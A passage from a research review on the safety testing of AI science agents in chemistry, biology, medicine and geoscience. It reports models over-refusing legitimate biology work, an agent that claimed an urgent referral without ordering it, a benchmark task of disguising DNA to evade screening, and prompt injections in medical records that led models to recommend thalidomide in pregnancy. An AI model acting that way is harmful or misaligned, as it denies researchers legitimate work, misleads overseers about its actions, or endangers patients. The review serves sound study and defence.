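Some later developers extended the checks, but the evidence is incomplete for two of the agents most closely related to ChemCrow. One, CACTUS, automates calculations such as how drug-like a molecule is. Ramos, Collison and White (2024), in *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*, write that it was inspired by ChemCrow and keeps a person involved in the search for new molecules. A person can catch errors, but their involvement doesn't establish whether CACTUS also screens for dangerous compounds. An agent that only calculates properties has less need to check synthesis requests, although predicted properties also guided the 2022 demonstration.

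Yu and colleagues built ChemToolAgent on ChemCrow, adding 16 new tools and improving six existing ones. ChemCrow has a separate group of safety tools, but Yu and colleagues sort their 29 tools into general, molecule and reaction tools. They may have kept the safety checks among the molecule tools. Bran and colleagues had said that new tools might need stronger safeguards, but Yu and colleagues don't discuss misuse in their main text or their list of limitations. They focus on whether tools make the answers more accurate.

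*SciToolAgent* includes a safety check on the products of reactions. In one example, the agent predicted a reaction's product, and the safety module identified it as toxic and advised precautions. Two general-purpose agent designs used for comparison had no such check. The module's warning helps a chemist avoid an accident, but a malicious user could ignore it.

*SciTrace* (2026) extends safety checks from single steps to whole sequences. In a worked example, each of an agent's tool calls passes on its own, but together they form a dangerous plan. The system scores the whole sequence and blocks it.

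Agents that run laboratory equipment need checks on the procedure as well as the compound. The robotic platform that ChemCrow uses rejects instructions it can't carry out, such as a step with too little solvent, and ChemCrow revises the procedure until the platform accepts it. Bran and colleagues say this eases concerns about laboratory safety, but a procedure that the platform can carry out may still be hazardous.

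At a cloud laboratory, where users control the equipment remotely, the agent Coscientist wrote valid code to analyse a harmless caffeine sample. The equipment ran the code, but an air bubble entered the instrument along with the sample. Boiko and colleagues concluded that cloud laboratories need automated quality control. They still consider fully monitored cloud laboratories safer than machines merely connected to the internet, because the companies that run the laboratories can screen and monitor the work.

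More agents now work with laboratory results. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM-RDF, which uses reaction yields and spectra to develop syntheses, and ORGANA, which uses visual feedback while it runs experiments. The paper recommends permissions, conditions for aborting an experiment and audit records for any agent that acts in a laboratory. These controls would go well beyond ChemCrow's single request for the user's permission, but the recommendation doesn't show which laboratory agents already have them.

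## How do biologists handle misuse of their agents?

ChemCrow's list check can stop a run whatever the user says. CRISPR-GPT, an agent that helps biologists design gene-editing experiments, started with a safeguard that left the decision to the user. Its developers, most of them at Stanford and Princeton, later added a check that stops the agent. Only about 3% of the biological models in Epoch AI's count have a documented safeguard.

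### CRISPR-GPT's warning

CRISPR is a gene-editing technique in which a short piece of RNA, the guide RNA, leads an enzyme to a chosen place in a cell's DNA. The agent CRISPR-GPT recommends a version of the technique, designs the guide RNA and drafts the laboratory protocol. Its developers' main ethical worry was heritable editing, which makes changes to eggs, sperm or embryos that can pass to later generations. It is illegal in the United States and many other countries.

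*CRISPR-GPT* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes a safeguard that first requires users to specify the organism they are editing. The agent then checks whether the target is human tissue or a human organ. If it is, the agent shows a warning, links to an international moratorium on heritable editing, and asks the user to confirm that they understand the risk and have read the guidelines. Once the user confirms, the design work continues.

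This is a warning rather than a refusal. Refusing every human target would block many legitimate experiments that edit human cells in a dish, where no child can inherit the change. It would have blocked the team's own demonstration, in which a scientist new to gene editing used the team's agent to switch off four genes in a line of human skin cancer cells.

But someone planning to edit an embryo would get the same warning as that scientist and could also click through it. Like ChemCrow's request for permission, the warning helps honest users but doesn't stop anyone who means harm. Huang and colleagues mention "restrictions on its use in human subjects" in their introduction, but in the procedure they describe, a human target never stops the agent.

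The published version, *CRISPR-GPT for agentic automation of gene-editing experiments* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), kept the warning and added a check for requests to edit human germline cells (those that give rise to eggs and sperm) or dangerous viruses. Either kind of request triggers an error message and ends the process. Stanford University (2025) gives human embryos as another example of a target the agent will reject.

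CRISPR-GPT screens requests against a list of keywords, according to the paper's supplement. Like ChemCrow's list of chemicals, the check works the same way every time and doesn't rely on the base model's judgement. But it matches words, so it could miss a dangerous request that uses none of the listed terms. The protection depends on the check catching the request, because the agent is still able to help with what the check is meant to block. For example, the part that recommends how to get the editing tools into cells has a category covering human embryos.

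The team tested the safeguards by submitting requests about targets of concern and checking whether the agent proceeded. The supplement describes this test but does not give the number of requests or the share the agent blocked. Boiko and colleagues gave both numbers for their small study of Coscientist.

### Google's Co-Scientist

The largest test by an agent's own developers is Google's test of Co-Scientist, which proposes and ranks research hypotheses and is unrelated to the chemistry agent Coscientist. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) lists safety as one of five default criteria for a hypothesis, along with qualities such as novelty and plausibility. One of the system's agents acts as a peer reviewer. It first checks each hypothesis, including its ethics, without searching the web, and discards unsuitable ones. Because this check relies on a language model's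 judgement, it could recognise dangers missing from any keyword list, but it could also make mistakes that a list wouldn't.

The developers tested the system on 1,200 adversarial research goals and just over 2,000 safe ones, and it passed every check. The safe goals matter because a system that rejected everything would score perfectly on the adversarial goals alone.

Zero failures in 1,200 attempts is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.25% (3/1,200), the upper end of a 95% confidence interval if the attempts were independent. That limit applies only to goals like the ones in the test, not to adaptive attacks. Google provides the test data only on request, which makes the result harder for others to check. Independent tests are also useful, and outside researchers have run attacks on two other biomedical agents, Biomni and STELLA.

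### How much could an agent help?

Biosecurity researchers worry that agents will help people do dangerous work they couldn't otherwise do. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on three tasks. One is to design DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, which is everyday work in molecular biology. Another is to program a laboratory robot to join fragments. The third, which is plainly dual-use, is to disguise a sequence so that it gets past the safety screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders.

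The team gave eight base models software tools and ran each model ten times per task. They also paid experienced biologists to do the tasks without AI, with up to five hours for each task. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the biologists averaged 0.33 for designing fragments, 0.22 for evading screening and 0.20 for programming the robot. Every model that attempted a task beat the median biologist on it.

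Some of that gap reflects programming skill, since all three tasks involved Python and some of the experts lost marks for faulty code rather than faulty biology. The comparison groups were also small, with nine to 13 experts per task. Still, the robot scripts worked outside the simulator. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote code to assemble the standard test DNA from a commercial kit, while a person passed error messages back to it, and all three attempts succeeded.

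Refusals affected ABC-Bench's results, although the benchmark wasn't designed to measure them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at the screening task, even though its wording hid the malicious purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese open-weight models rarely refused anything. Claude Opus 4.6 also refused more than half of its attempts at the everyday fragment-design task, so its perfect score there covers only the attempts it didn't refuse.

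Doing well on a benchmark is different from helping a novice cause harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the trials that measured such help. In a randomised study of 153 people, novices with access to language models from mid-2025 weren't significantly better at completing laboratory tasks, though they made slightly more progress on intermediate steps. But in a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, novices with a language model were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet.

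Chan and colleagues conclude that AI currently helps much more with digital work than with physical work. This makes the laboratory trial less reassuring about agents, because most biology agents work on computers, and one connected to a robot could also do some of the physical steps. The trial also used models now well over a year old. Chan and colleagues add that an agent's software can provide help that its base model would have refused to give.

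### When legitimate work gets blocked

Some biologists complain that general-purpose models refuse legitimate requests. Before building their agent, the CRISPR-GPT team tried such models on ordinary questions. When they asked for guide RNA sequences for a human gene involved in cancer, Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, declined on ethical grounds and advised them to consult a biosafety committee. It did supply sequences for a mouse gene. The team listed the refusal among the failures of general-purpose models. GPT-4 answered the question about the human gene, but its sequences didn't match the gene at all. For a biologist in a hurry, an error given without warning could easily be worse than a refusal.

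A refusal is more disruptive in an agent than in a chatbot. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) point out that if the base model refuses at any step of a long task, the whole task ends. If a model wrongly refuses 5% of the time at each step, independently, its chance of finishing a ten-step task is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test of protein-design agents in which three of the six leading models refused every task.

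*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measures both problems with 107 agent tasks written by fourteen experts. Of these, 61 are routine analyses adapted from published research, many with alarming vocabulary. The other 46 are invented "red-team" tasks that look harmless but conceal a hazard in the attached data, such as a sequence file. An agent has to analyse the data to notice the hazard, so the benchmark tests skill as well as caution.

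The team ran each of 16 combinations of model and harness three times on every task. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks, which were legitimate work, and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks, which concealed hazards. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the red-team tasks.

Most of the refusals came from the AI companies' filters, not from the models. With GPT-5.5, for example, the company's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model declined only another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters react to surface wording. The two refusal rates rose and fell together across the 16 combinations (a correlation of 0.91), which fits that explanation.

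The benchmark's design contributes to this result. The experts filled the routine tasks with words likely to trigger a filter and kept the most obvious ones out of the red-team tasks. The benchmark therefore shows that carefully disguised bad requests get past current filters, but not that AI systems usually refuse good requests more often than bad ones, because most bad requests may not be so well disguised.

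Broader filters would catch more hazards, but they can also remove far more legitimate research. In *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, Meng and Zhang (2025) tried three filters for removing risky papers from a collection of coronavirus research before training a model on it. The narrowest filter removed 0.46% of the papers, and the broadest removed 70.40%.

Another option is to have the agent screen tasks for hazards. In a second version of their test, Wintermute and colleagues asked agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and the Grok models correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the red-team tasks, up from 13%. But GPT-5.5 also rejected more legitimate work. In one harness, the model itself rejected 20% of the routine tasks, compared with 4% when asked to do them. The company filters blocked so many requests that few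 runs tested the model's own judgement, so these figures are preliminary.

To protect patients' privacy, CRISPR-GPT blocks any stretch of 20 or more DNA letters in a request from reaching an outside language model. This rule is sensible for medical data, but it also prevents the model from detecting that a long sequence is dangerous.

BioSecBench-Refusal used general-purpose harnesses, such as Claude Code, so its results don't show how CRISPR-GPT or Co-Scientist would perform. Other teams can't easily run the benchmark on those agents, because Wintermute and colleagues have published only two example tasks and restrict access to the full set.

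### Why a refusal rate can mislead

The model that refuses most often is not necessarily the safest. Suppose three models each receive 100 legitimate requests and 100 dangerous ones.

| Invented model | Legitimate requests refused | Dangerous requests refused | Overall refusal rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 95 | 92.5% | 0.05 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0 |
| C | 5 | 75 | 40% | 0.70 |

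Model A has the highest refusal rate, but it refuses nearly everything. Model B might as well toss a coin. Model C comes last on refusal rate and is much the best at telling the two kinds of request apart. Youden's J, the measure that Weidener and colleagues use, captures this:

J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of legitimate requests refused

A perfect model would score 1, and one that refuses both kinds equally often would score 0.

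Weidener and colleagues found examples of this problem. Their benchmark has 141 prompts in groups of three. Each group asks for the same protein-design work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. Of 19 models, Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked seventh on refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 refused 94.9% of the prompts. A third of the prompts were about harmless proteins, so it must have refused at least 85% of those.

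J also has limits, because it weights both kinds of mistake equally. A model that refuses 30% of dangerous requests and no legitimate ones scores 0.30, and so does a model that refuses 95% of dangerous requests and 65% of legitimate ones. A biologist would probably choose the first model, while someone working to prevent a pandemic might choose the second.

J also doesn't account for how rare dangerous requests are. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million requests, Model C would stop 75 of the 100 dangerous ones and also refuse nearly 50,000 legitimate ones, or about 670 for every dangerous request it stopped. That many refusals could be justified if one of the 75 would have led to a catastrophe, but not if none would have led to harm. Much of the dispute over refusal is about how likely dangerous requests are to lead to harm, and the trials of how much AI helps novices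 haven't settled that question.

### Who should get an answer?

Biologists and biosecurity researchers also have to agree on which requests are dangerous, but the benchmarks differ on this. BioSecBench-Refusal counts designing molecules that bind to a toxin as a routine task, since a scientist might do this when developing an antivenom. RefusalBench puts a very similar request in its riskiest group, where a refusal raises a model's J. A model that refuses both requests could therefore lose credit on the first benchmark and gain it on the second. Wintermute and colleagues accept that there is no single correct refusal rate, and that a public chatbot should be stricter than a service for verified scientists.

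*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 542 questions, written by fifteen experts and grouped by who should get an answer. Of these, 249 cover a narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, and models should refuse them for nearly everyone. Another 149 concern dual-use research, which models should refuse to discuss with the general public but could discuss with verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some come close to the boundary, and models should always answer them.

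Under this scheme, refusing all 149 dual-use questions would be right for a public chatbot but wrong for a tool that only vetted virologists can use. BioTIER puts questions directly to a model, so it doesn't test what an agent does over many steps. Scientists could still use it to choose a base model if they know who will use the agent.

Marshall and colleagues want developers to adopt a common minimum standard, because a user refused by one model can ask another that will answer. Models differ widely even on requests that openly seek harm. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 such prompts and gave each one to every model five times. Seven models refused all 75 times, while Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts.

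The instructions a builder writes for an agent can matter almost as much as the choice of model. In a smaller test on five models, Weidener and colleagues varied the general instructions that came before each request. The refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points. The other three models' rates changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points, so a biologist who builds an agent on one of them could change how often it refuses by rewording its instructions.

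## How do medical researchers test their agents for harm?

Medical researchers test their agents by red teaming, and count an attack as successful if the agent's answer could harm a patient, reveal private information, or treat some patients worse than others for no clinical reason. Misuse tests of biology agents check instead whether the agent refuses dangerous requests. Medical researchers focus on the answers because most medical requests are legitimate, but a wrong answer can still hurt a patient, for example when a doctor asks for a dose.

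### The Stanford workshop

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where 80 clinicians, students and engineers tried to make ChatGPT fail. Every team included at least one physician and one person with a computing background. The organisers asked teams for prompts that could come up in real care and ruled out crude provocations, such as ordering the model to be racist.

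The participants wrote 376 prompts, which the researchers ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 with and without internet access, and later GPT-4o. Of the 1,504 responses, 303 (20.1%) were inappropriate. Among these, 156 contained factual errors, 101 showed bias, 71 posed a risk to the patient's safety and 31 had a privacy problem. Some had more than one of these problems.

These models are long out of date. The participants also wrote prompts they expected to cause trouble, so 20.1% isn't an error rate for ordinary use. But 81 of the prompts got an acceptable answer from GPT-3.5 and an inappropriate one from a newer version. Some of those reversals may be chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on a second try. Still, a hospital can't assume an upgrade preserves everything that worked before.

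Many of the errors were hard to spot without medical training. One patient's notes listed a C-section, but the model wrote that she had never been pregnant. In another case, the model cited three real papers, none of which supported its advice. The wording of a request also affected how models responded. Models recognized that a patient's health information shouldn't be left in a public place, but when a user asked for a letter containing such information to leave in one, they wrote it.

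The teams graded the responses first, but people from different fields disagreed about what was appropriate. Six medical students then regraded every response against what a clinician would recommend, with two reviewing each response and a third settling disagreements. Medical students are better judges of this than crowdworkers, but these students may have missed errors that a specialist would catch.

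The reviewers also marked GPT-4 down for refusing to give the dose of an antidepressant for a 92-year-old woman with depression and insomnia. A tester looking only for forbidden content would have had no reason to flag the refusal.

### Changing the question until the model fails

A published set of prompts is less useful as a test because developers can train their models on it. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) built automated attackers that rewrite the questions during the test. They tried these attackers on models from 2024 and 2025.

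Their main test starts from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The 16 models in this test had a median score of 86%, which fell to 80% when the instructions said that more than one option could be correct. The team then took 100 questions that each model had answered correctly and let an attacking agent alter them in six ways.

| Change to the question | Does the correct answer change? |
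|---|---|
| Replace the correct option with one saying that none is correct | Yes |
| Reverse the question, for example by asking which treatment is not the best | Yes |
| Insert an impossible measurement, such as a body temperature of 48°C, and an option for reporting it | Yes |
| Add plausible wrong options | No |
| Add irrelevant details | No |
| Add a misleading hint, such as a colleague's preference for a wrong answer | No |

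The attacker sees the model's previous answers and can combine changes. It has up to five rounds and stops as soon as the model gets the question wrong. Under attack, the models got 94% of the questions they had originally answered correctly wrong. Even the most robust model, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 69% wrong.

The 94% failure rate isn't an estimate of how often the models would answer doctors' questions incorrectly, because the attacker has the correct answer and needs to succeed only once. Most models failed within three rounds, and an independent 61% chance of failing in each round would produce a failure rate of about 94% overall.

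Some of the altered questions were also faulty. Two physicians checked samples and accepted 96% of the reversed questions but only 86% of those with extra options. Reversing the question was the most effective single change, with an average success rate of 60%. A reversed question partly tests careful reading, though a doctor may well need to ask which drug to avoid.

A second test avoids some of these objections. Pan and colleagues took 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, which has marking criteria written by physicians, and altered each case only once. In 76% of cases on average, the six best models then failed a criterion they had met before the change, so multiple-choice questions and repeated attempts can't fully explain these failures.

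The privacy test used 81 requests that a model could not fulfil without breaching privacy rules. Without any attack, the models complied with 86% of them, and they still complied with 67% when explicitly told to obey privacy law. In the bias test, adding one misleading sentence, such as an appeal to a senior doctor's opinion, changed the model's recommendation 81% of the time, and changing the patient's identity did so 24% of the time. The team counted any change, so some may have been harmless.

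### Who checks the automated judge?

Large tests need automated scoring, which can miss clinical harm. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 690 scenarios written by clinicians. GPT-5 scored the responses, and people reviewed 760 of them, about 10%, covering every high-risk scenario and a random sample of routine ones.

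The reviewers made most of their corrections in cases involving suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions. GPT-5 had overrated sympathetic answers that left out an essential safety step. It also missed some cases where a model changed its recommendation based on the patient's demographic group for no clinical reason.

GPT-5, the judge, was also one of the 11 models tested, and it came second with an average of 0.979 out of 1. Language models sometimes favour their own answers, so a different judge would have been more convincing. The team all work for John Snow Labs, a health care AI company. Their most useful result, which doesn't depend on the ranking, is that Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored zero on at least one scenario. A high average therefore doesn't rule out a serious failure with an individual patient, such as someone with chest pain.

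All three studies tested GPT-4o. It gave inappropriate responses to 20.4% of the Stanford prompts, averaged 0.948 on Feier's scenarios, and lost at least 69% of its correct answers under Pan's attacks. The studies may have used slightly different releases of the model, but most of the contrast comes from differences between the tests. A hospital that read only one of these papers could conclude that GPT-4o was nearly ready for use or completely unfit for it, depending on the paper.

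Hospitals could also run their own tests. *The PIEE Cycle* (Trabilsy, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for clinicians with no background in AI. The name stands for planning, information gathering, execution and evaluation. A team might start with a specific worry, such as whether a model recognises which feverish infants need urgent care. It then studies the model's known defences, writes and runs attacks, and scores the answers for false statements, bias and breaches of medical ethics. The team repeats the cycle when the model or the clinical guidelines change.

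One of PIEE's attacks is an adaptive attack from AI security research. In another, the tester exploits the hospital hierarchy by posing as a senior doctor. Only 7 of the 44 studies in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026) used red teaming, so a simple procedure could be useful. But PIEE is still a concept that Trabilsy and colleagues are validating, and they warn that the manual work may take a lot of time.

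### Polaris and its checking agents

Most of this work tests chat models. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) excludes systems that only answer questions from its definition of an agent. By that definition, Chang, Pan and Feier all tested models, though Pan used agents to attack them.

Polaris, a phone system that talks to patients, handles low-risk calls such as check-ins after a hospital stay and doesn't make diagnoses. *Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) describes how specialist agents check the main agent's work. For example, if a patient has taken 80 mg of a drug at once instead of 40 mg twice a day, the medication specialist should notice. Another specialist checks for worrying symptoms. When it detects one, the main agent asks a set of follow-up questions, and the specialist decides whether to transfer the call to a human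 nurse.

The nurses and physicians who played patients rated the advice for harm. Sixty of the nurses also had calls with human nurses, for comparison.

| Effect of the advice | Human nurses, rated by nurses | Polaris, rated by nurses | Polaris, rated by physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing incorrect | 81.2% | 96.9% | 96.2% |
| Incorrect but harmless | 14.7% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Minor harm | 4.1% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
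| Severe harm | 0% | 0.04% | 0.15% |
| Death | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Polaris made fewer errors than the nurses by this measure, but only Polaris received any ratings of severe harm. The comparison doesn't show which is safer. A rate of 0.04% is one call in 2,500, and 60 people probably didn't make enough calls to the human nurses to reveal a risk that small. The raters also knew when they were talking to an AI system. The company that makes Polaris ran the study, and it left out participants whose first calls were very short, which may have removed some calls that went badly.

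The participants were told to portray patients accurately, so this test resembled ordinary use more than red teaming. Separate tests of the specialists were more demanding. When patients mentioned how much of an over-the-counter medicine they were taking, Polaris responded correctly 82% of the time, compared with 58% for nurses and 38% for GPT-4. The published tests of individual skills also cover lab results, diet, privacy and hospital policy, but not the transfer to a human nurse, which matters most in an emergency.

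*Improving the Safety and Trustworthiness of Medical AI via Multi-Agent Evaluation Loops* (Ghafoor, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tests the use of agents to check a model's answers to 900 adversarial prompts. One model answers, two others score the answer for ethics and risk, and the first model revises it up to five times. When DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers, the share of answers in the two highest risk levels fell from 35% to zero.

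The models that required the revisions also scored the results, so the test can't detect problems that they all miss. The published counts also conflict, with one showing that 52 answers never passed and another showing that all 900 did. An answer also had to avoid any recommendation that would require consulting a clinician. That rule might suit a public chatbot, but it would make the system nearly useless to a doctor choosing a treatment.

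### Attacks through the patient's record

An agent that reads medical records is exposed to prompt injection, because notes and retrieved documents come from many sources. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulated such attacks on chat models. Five clinicians graded 12 scenarios by how much harm bad advice could do. The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of 108 conversations with an injection (94.4%) and in 4 of 108 without one.

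Those were small, cheap models. The team then tried three flagship models from 2025 on one scenario, in which the injection promoted thalidomide, a drug known to cause birth defects, to a pregnant patient. The attack worked in 14 of 15 attempts.

In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested systems in which several agents discuss a case before deciding. Discussion gave no consistent protection against planted claims. In one system running on a Llama model, an injected passage turned 60.9% of correct answers into the attacker's choice, compared with 52.2% for the same model working alone. A different system, running on a Qwen model, did somewhat better than that model alone, with 21.7% of correct answers changed compared with 28.7%. The agents all read the same record, so the same passage can mislead them all.

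When the researchers asked models that had followed an injection to check the planted text against the patient's symptoms and test results, the models rejected it as unsupported 84% to 89% of the time. Sakib and colleagues used this to build a defence that separates the patient's findings from the opinions in the record, removes any opinion that the findings don't support, and has the system decide again.

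On MedQA questions, the defence cut the attack success rate to between 4% and 7% and hardly affected accuracy on clean records. It did less well on *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of medical prompt injections that grades answers by clinical harm, where it roughly halved the share of harmful answers to between 12% and 20%. MPIB asks for written recommendations, which are closer to real clinical advice than exam answers. A forged test result might also be harder to catch than a forged opinion, because the defence treats findings as evidence.

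Both studies measured whether an attack changed medical advice. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) points out that injections can also threaten patients' confidentiality. An agent with access to records can leak much more than a chatbot can.

### Unsafe actions that look like success

An agent can also harm a patient even when no one is attacking it. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests agents in a medical record system. In one run, the agent wrote that a patient needed an urgent cardiology referral but never ordered it. Anyone who read only the plan would have thought the referral was under way.

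*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested whether automated judges notice errors in medical agents' actions. Ghafouri started with correct runs from MedAgentBench, in which agents look up results and order drugs or tests, and made 416 copies, each with one error. The errors included the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or too low, and a missing lab check. Six language models then judged the originals and the copies.

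Her measure works like Youden's J, but is applied to faulty and correct runs instead of dangerous and legitimate requests. The table covers errors that leave the agent's final answer unchanged.

| What the judge saw | Score | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 54% |
| The above and the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 39% |
| The above and the record system's replies | 0.81 | 7% |
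| The above and the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 6% |

A judge that sees only the agent's final answer has to guess. Judges improved most when they could also see what the agent did and what the record contained. Seeing the agent's reasoning didn't help them overall, and it made them worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value.

MedAgentBench's original grader accepted all 38 runs with a missing lab check, so an agent can score highly on the benchmark while doing unsafe work. Together, the language-model judges and a rule-based checker that could read the full record caught 97% of the planted errors. Real errors may be harder to catch, because Ghafouri chose error types that rules can define. Nearly all the correct runs with medication orders were scripted rather than produced by an agent, and no clinician has reviewed her severity ratings.

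### What clinical trials can add

Red teaming can't show how often an agent harms patients, because the testers choose the cases. It also leaves out the people around the agent, such as a nurse who might catch an error or a patient who might ignore the advice. The agent might also prevent more harm than it causes. Mukherjee and colleagues present Polaris as a response to a shortage of nurses, so for some patients the alternative to a call from the agent may be no call. A clinical trial that randomly assigns real patients to care with or without the agent can measure all of this together.

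Trials are much worse at finding rare harms. If severe harm occurs in 0.04% of calls, a trial needs about 7,500 calls with the agent (3/0.0004) for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. It would need far more calls to show that the agent is safer than a nurse. An ethics board also wouldn't let researchers plant false advice in real patients' records, but a red team can do this safely in a simulation. A trial result applies to the version that patients used, whereas a red team can rerun its tests after every update.

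Chang and colleagues compare red teaming to the monitoring of drugs after they go on sale. Both can continue for as long as a product is in use, but drug monitoring collects reports of harm to actual patients. Red teaming is more like the laboratory testing that comes before a drug trial, and it can help investigators plan a trial of an agent. For example, investigators who know about the missing cardiology referral can plan to check whether the agent orders every urgent referral it recommends.

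## What does safety mean in geoscience agents?

Geoscientists have built agents to analyse satellite images, climate simulations and river data. They mostly judge these agents by whether the science is right, whereas medical researchers judge an agent by whether its answers could hurt a patient. The geoscientists' priority is sensible, because a wrong map or average can look normal. But checking the science doesn't show how these agents would respond to a user who means harm or to an attack by an outsider.

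### What three teams tested

Earth-Agent analyses satellite data with 104 tools, for jobs such as estimating ground temperature or finding objects in an image. In *Earth-Agent*, Feng, Lv and colleagues (2025) tested the agent on 248 questions prepared by experts. They scored its final answers and checked whether it chose the right tools, in the right order and with the right settings. Its final answers were most accurate with GPT-5 as the base model, at 66% correct.

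In their ethics statement, Feng and colleagues write that they followed the rules for using their datasets, used no personal information and did no experiments on people or animals. These points concern how the team carried out the research, not what other people might do with the finished agent.

*ClimateAgent* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that takes a question about an event such as a heat wave or a tropical cyclone and produces a report with figures. Li, Kim and colleagues tested it on 85 tasks, and GPT-4o graded the reports out of 10 for readability, scientific rigour, completeness and visual quality. ClimateAgent averaged 8.32, compared with 6.27 for the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The paper's main text has no section on ethics or limitations.

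ClimAgent, a separate system with a similar name, works on open-ended climate problems, including policy questions. Its developers, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026, *ClimAgent*), came closest to AI safety practice. They instructed the base model to refuse to produce hate speech, discrimination, violence or political disinformation. They also adapted this general content rule to their field by telling the model to avoid both unfounded alarmism and climate denial. They then read 100 randomly chosen runs and reports and found nothing offensive, toxic or scientifically misleading.

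Finding no problems in 100 samples is consistent with a true problem rate of up to about 3% (3/100). The samples also came from ordinary climate questions, which are unlikely to produce offensive answers. Nobody tried to provoke the model, so the check doesn't show whether the instructions would still work against someone determined to get around them.

The rest of that ethics statement covers data licences and the agent's energy use. Wang and colleagues list their reliance on other companies' models as a limitation, and they leave full-scale use in high-stakes policy work for the future. In the main text of their papers, none of the three teams reports testing its agent with harmful requests, prompt injections or adaptive attacks.

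### Recovering from errors

These papers focus much more on error recovery, and a test of it is easy to mistake for a safety test. To get data, ClimateAgent writes eight download scripts and runs them in turn until one works. If its analysis code crashes, it reads the error message and tries again. *GeoAgentBench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this kind of skill, with 53 mapping tasks in which agents run real tools and have to respond when one fails.

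Error recovery makes an agent more dependable, but it doesn't protect against misuse, because the agent will keep trying until the job is done even when the user is malicious.

Recovering from errors can also hide a mistake. ClimateAgent's eight scripts may request different regions, variables or ways of averaging over time, and the agent keeps the first one that runs. If the correct script fails for a technical reason, the agent could end up with the wrong data and no error message. Li and colleagues have a language model check the analysis code for scientific mistakes, but their published algorithm counts a step as a success if the code runs, even if the checker found a mistake. The software itself may be stricter.

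### How a plausible figure goes wrong

Zhou, Qian and Leung (2026) studied silent errors directly in *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* One task was to calculate the water balance of six large river basins, including the Amazon and the Danube, from a climate simulation.

Such a simulation divides the Earth's surface into grid cells, and coastal cells are part land and part sea. To get the average runoff for a basin, a scientist has to weight each cell by its land area. In one run, GPT-5 wrote a script that calculated each cell's area but ignored how much of it was land. The script still drew a polished figure, and the basin averages were within 1–2% of the correct values.

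An invented example with two cells of equal size shows how this happens. The inland cell is all land and has runoff of 2.0 mm a day. The coastal cell is half land and has runoff of 0.5 mm a day. With the land fractions included, the average is

(1 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 1.5 mm a day

Without them, it is

(2.0 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25 mm a day

The second answer is 17% too low because the sea in the coastal cell was counted as land. The error shrinks in a larger basin. With 19 of these inland cells and one coastal cell, the correct average is 1.962 and the wrong one is 1.925, a difference of less than 2% that few people would notice on a bar chart.

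A 2% error may not matter to someone who only wants to know which basin is wettest, but it can matter a lot in a water balance, where scientists subtract evaporation and runoff from rainfall. Suppose rainfall is 3.0 mm a day, evaporation is 1.9 and runoff is 1.0, which leaves 0.1. If the rainfall figure alone is 2% too low, the remainder drops to 0.04, a fall of 60%. GPT-5's omission affected all three quantities, so its errors would have partly cancelled out.

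### Do validated tools prevent silent errors?

Zhou and colleagues compared letting a model write its own analysis script with restricting it to 24 validated tools maintained by experts. Under the restriction, the model could only choose the tools, their settings and how data passed between them. Six models attempted each of seven hydrology tasks four times with each method, for a total of 168 runs per method.

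| Result of first attempt | Own script | Validated tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9 (5%) | 137 (82%) |
| Silent error | 27 (16%) | 8 (5%) |
| Obviously wrong | 21 (13%) | 0 |
| Crash | 111 (66%) | 23 (14%) |

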